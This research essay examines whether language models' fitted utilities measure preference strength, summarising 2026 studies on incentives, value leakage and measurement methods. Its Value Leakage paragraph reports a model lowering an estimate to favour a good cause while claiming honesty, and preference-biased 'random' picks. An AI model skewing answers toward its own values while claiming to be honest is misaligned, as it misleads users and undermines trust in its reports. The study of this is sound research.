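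These arguments make it hard to accept that consistency alone measures the strength of a language model's preferences. Consistency might still correlate with strength, but finding out requires evidence from outside the choice format.

### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

If a model's fitted utilities measured how much it wants each outcome, it should work harder for outcomes with higher utilities. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a June 2026 study by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

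Zhou and Ackerman first fitted each model's utilities in four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. They then asked the models to write essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each model did each task twice, with prompts that differed only in whether the promised outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking.

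Three other language models judged the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The study produced 8,400 pairs, and the judges reached a verdict on 3,865 of them. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same procedure with other changes to the prompt, to check that the tasks and the judges could reveal any difference in quality.

| Difference between the two prompts | Side whose wins are counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
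|---|---|---|---|
| Plea for maximum effort, or no plea | Plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | High-utility | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-utility outcome, or care at a children's hospital | High-utility | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

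The high-utility outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort improved the work in 25 of them. The result was similar when the models reasoned before writing essays, and it held on tasks with objectively correct answers. The models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems with a high-utility outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-utility one and 57.3% with none.

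The fitted rankings predicted held-out choices well, so the order of a model's preferences can be stable and predictable when it chooses between outcomes without affecting how well it works for them. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences do not act as incentives. This is fair for the seven models and the tasks they tested, but they left out the most advanced models because of cost.

A model may also do its best for any user, as a professional translator does careful work for clients they dislike. Pleas for effort improved the models' work, so they were not already at their limit, but a model could respond to instructions about quality and still treat the sponsor's plans as irrelevant to the job. The harmful outcomes made the work worse, which counts against this as a full explanation. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid,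 and did not place them in the fitted rankings, so we don't know how large a utility gap separates them from an ordinary outcome.

### Whether wider gaps produced more effort

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the high-utility side won more often when the utility gap between the outcomes was wider. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23. Each additional unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14, so they found no reliable relationship.

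The interval is consistent with a modest effect. If the odds rise by 3% per unit, the win rate goes from 50% at the narrowest gap to 53% at the widest. At the upper end of the interval, it reaches about 63% at the widest gap, still well below the 76.8% for a plea. The tenth of the pairs with the widest gaps had a win rate of 57.3%, the highest of any tenth. If each tenth contains about 390 decided pairs, that is nearly three standard errors above 50%. However, it is the most extreme of ten results, and the pairs share models and tasks, so it is a reason to test wider gaps rather than evidence that they matter.

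This analysis can't show how to compare gaps between models, for reasons that lie in the fits:

- The researchers fitted each model and each domain separately, so a gap of 2 in one model's ranking of religions has no fixed relationship to a gap of 2 in another model's ranking of countries.
- They collected the choices at a temperature of zero, where the answers contain no sampling noise. The size of a gap then reflects mostly how many places apart two outcomes are in the ranking.
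- The utilities appear to have a standard deviation of 1 in each fit. The median gap was 2.32, and comparing the top and bottom thirds of an evenly spaced list with that standard deviation would give 2.31. If so, the normalization had already removed any overall difference in strength between models.

Even a better-designed experiment can't calibrate a scale if it finds no effect. To say that one model's utility gap corresponds to twice as much effort as another's, a researcher needs a task on which both models exert more effort for outcomes they prefer.

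### Settings where preferences do affect behaviour

Other studies from 2026 did find such effects. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice and refusals are choices between options, so they are closer to the original preference questions than essay quality is.

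Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Swapping the two sides shows how far a model's values pull its estimate, and most models' estimates changed with the swap. In one example, an estimate below 40 million spots would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its figure to 36 million, while claiming to give its honest answer.

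In another test, models stated which leisure activities they preferred and then, in a separate conversation, were asked to pick one of two activities at random for a user. For the GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models, the supposedly random picks correlated with the stated preferences. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

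The money transfer result seems to contradict the results on writing tasks. This may be because effort on a transfer directly produces the outcome the model favours, while a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition against unknown rivals. The experiments also differ in their models and in how they measure effort, and the transfer result is preliminary.

Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. The GPT models showed less bias than the Claude models in the donation bet, but this could mean either that they care less about good causes or that their values are less likely to influence their answers. Utility gaps are ambiguous in a similar way, because a larger gap could reflect either stronger preferences or more consistent choices. A measure of behaviour outside the choice format can therefore have its own scale problem.

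### Evidence that could give magnitudes a meaning

Lotteries between fixed endpoints measure how far apart a model places its outcomes, and the measurement doesn't depend on how consistent the model's choices are. Economists have long worried that lotteries also measure attitudes to risk. A risk-averse model might reject a gamble on $500,000 because of the risk, even if it assigns the money a high utility. *Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020), a paper on assigning items to people, leaves lotteries out of its model partly because of this worry.

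Yamin, Tang and colleagues take a related approach to decisions under uncertainty in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model how likely each state of the world is and which action it would choose, then fit the costs that best explain its actions. This separates the model's beliefs from the costs it assigns to errors. For example, a model that orders a medical test for nearly every patient may assign the disease a high probability, or may treat a missed case as much worse than an unnecessary test. The fitted costs can be compared with each other within one model, but they still have no common unit across models.

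The burdens a model accepts to get an outcome could measure its preference more directly. A researcher could offer a model a preferred outcome if it first completes some number of tedious data-entry rows, and find the number at which it accepts half the time. If, for example, that number is 10 for both models A and B, they value the outcome equally in terms of rows, although B's fitted gap is four times as wide. If the number is 40 for B and 10 for A, B's wider gap may reflect a stronger preference, but B may also mind the rows less. Testing several burdens, such as extra steps, delay and giving up another good, would help separate these explanations. If B accepts four times as much of each, indifference to one of them is a less likely explanation. The burdens also have to be real to the model in some way, because a hypothetical question about data entry would only be another choice between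 two sentences.

A researcher could also use this kind of behaviour to compare the normalizations. With many models, they could check whether gaps with the noise fixed at 1 or gaps with the spread fixed at 1 better predict how many rows each model accepts, or how far its estimates move in a donation bet. If the gaps with the noise fixed at 1 predict better, consistent choice carries some information about strength. The behaviour should be measured in a natural unit, such as rows or percentage change in an estimate, because consistency affects both fitted gaps and choice frequencies, and will make them correlate even when strength plays no part.

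Allowing a model to answer "no preference" could show how many of its consistent choices are trivial. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that forcing a choice between two options mixes genuine preferences with other influences. If a model always picks the blue pen when forced to choose but says it has no preference when allowed to, its consistency is poor evidence of a strong preference. The "no preference" answer may also be biased, because some models may have learned in training to avoid taking sides.

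Estimates from one setting may not hold in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard questionnaires with those estimated from strategic games. One weight, θ_env, was high for every model in the questionnaires but substantially lower in the games. The weight on inequality between players was close to zero in both. A change in noise between the two settings can't easily explain this, because it would rescale all the weights together. When weights differ this much between settings, a claim about their size has to name the setting.
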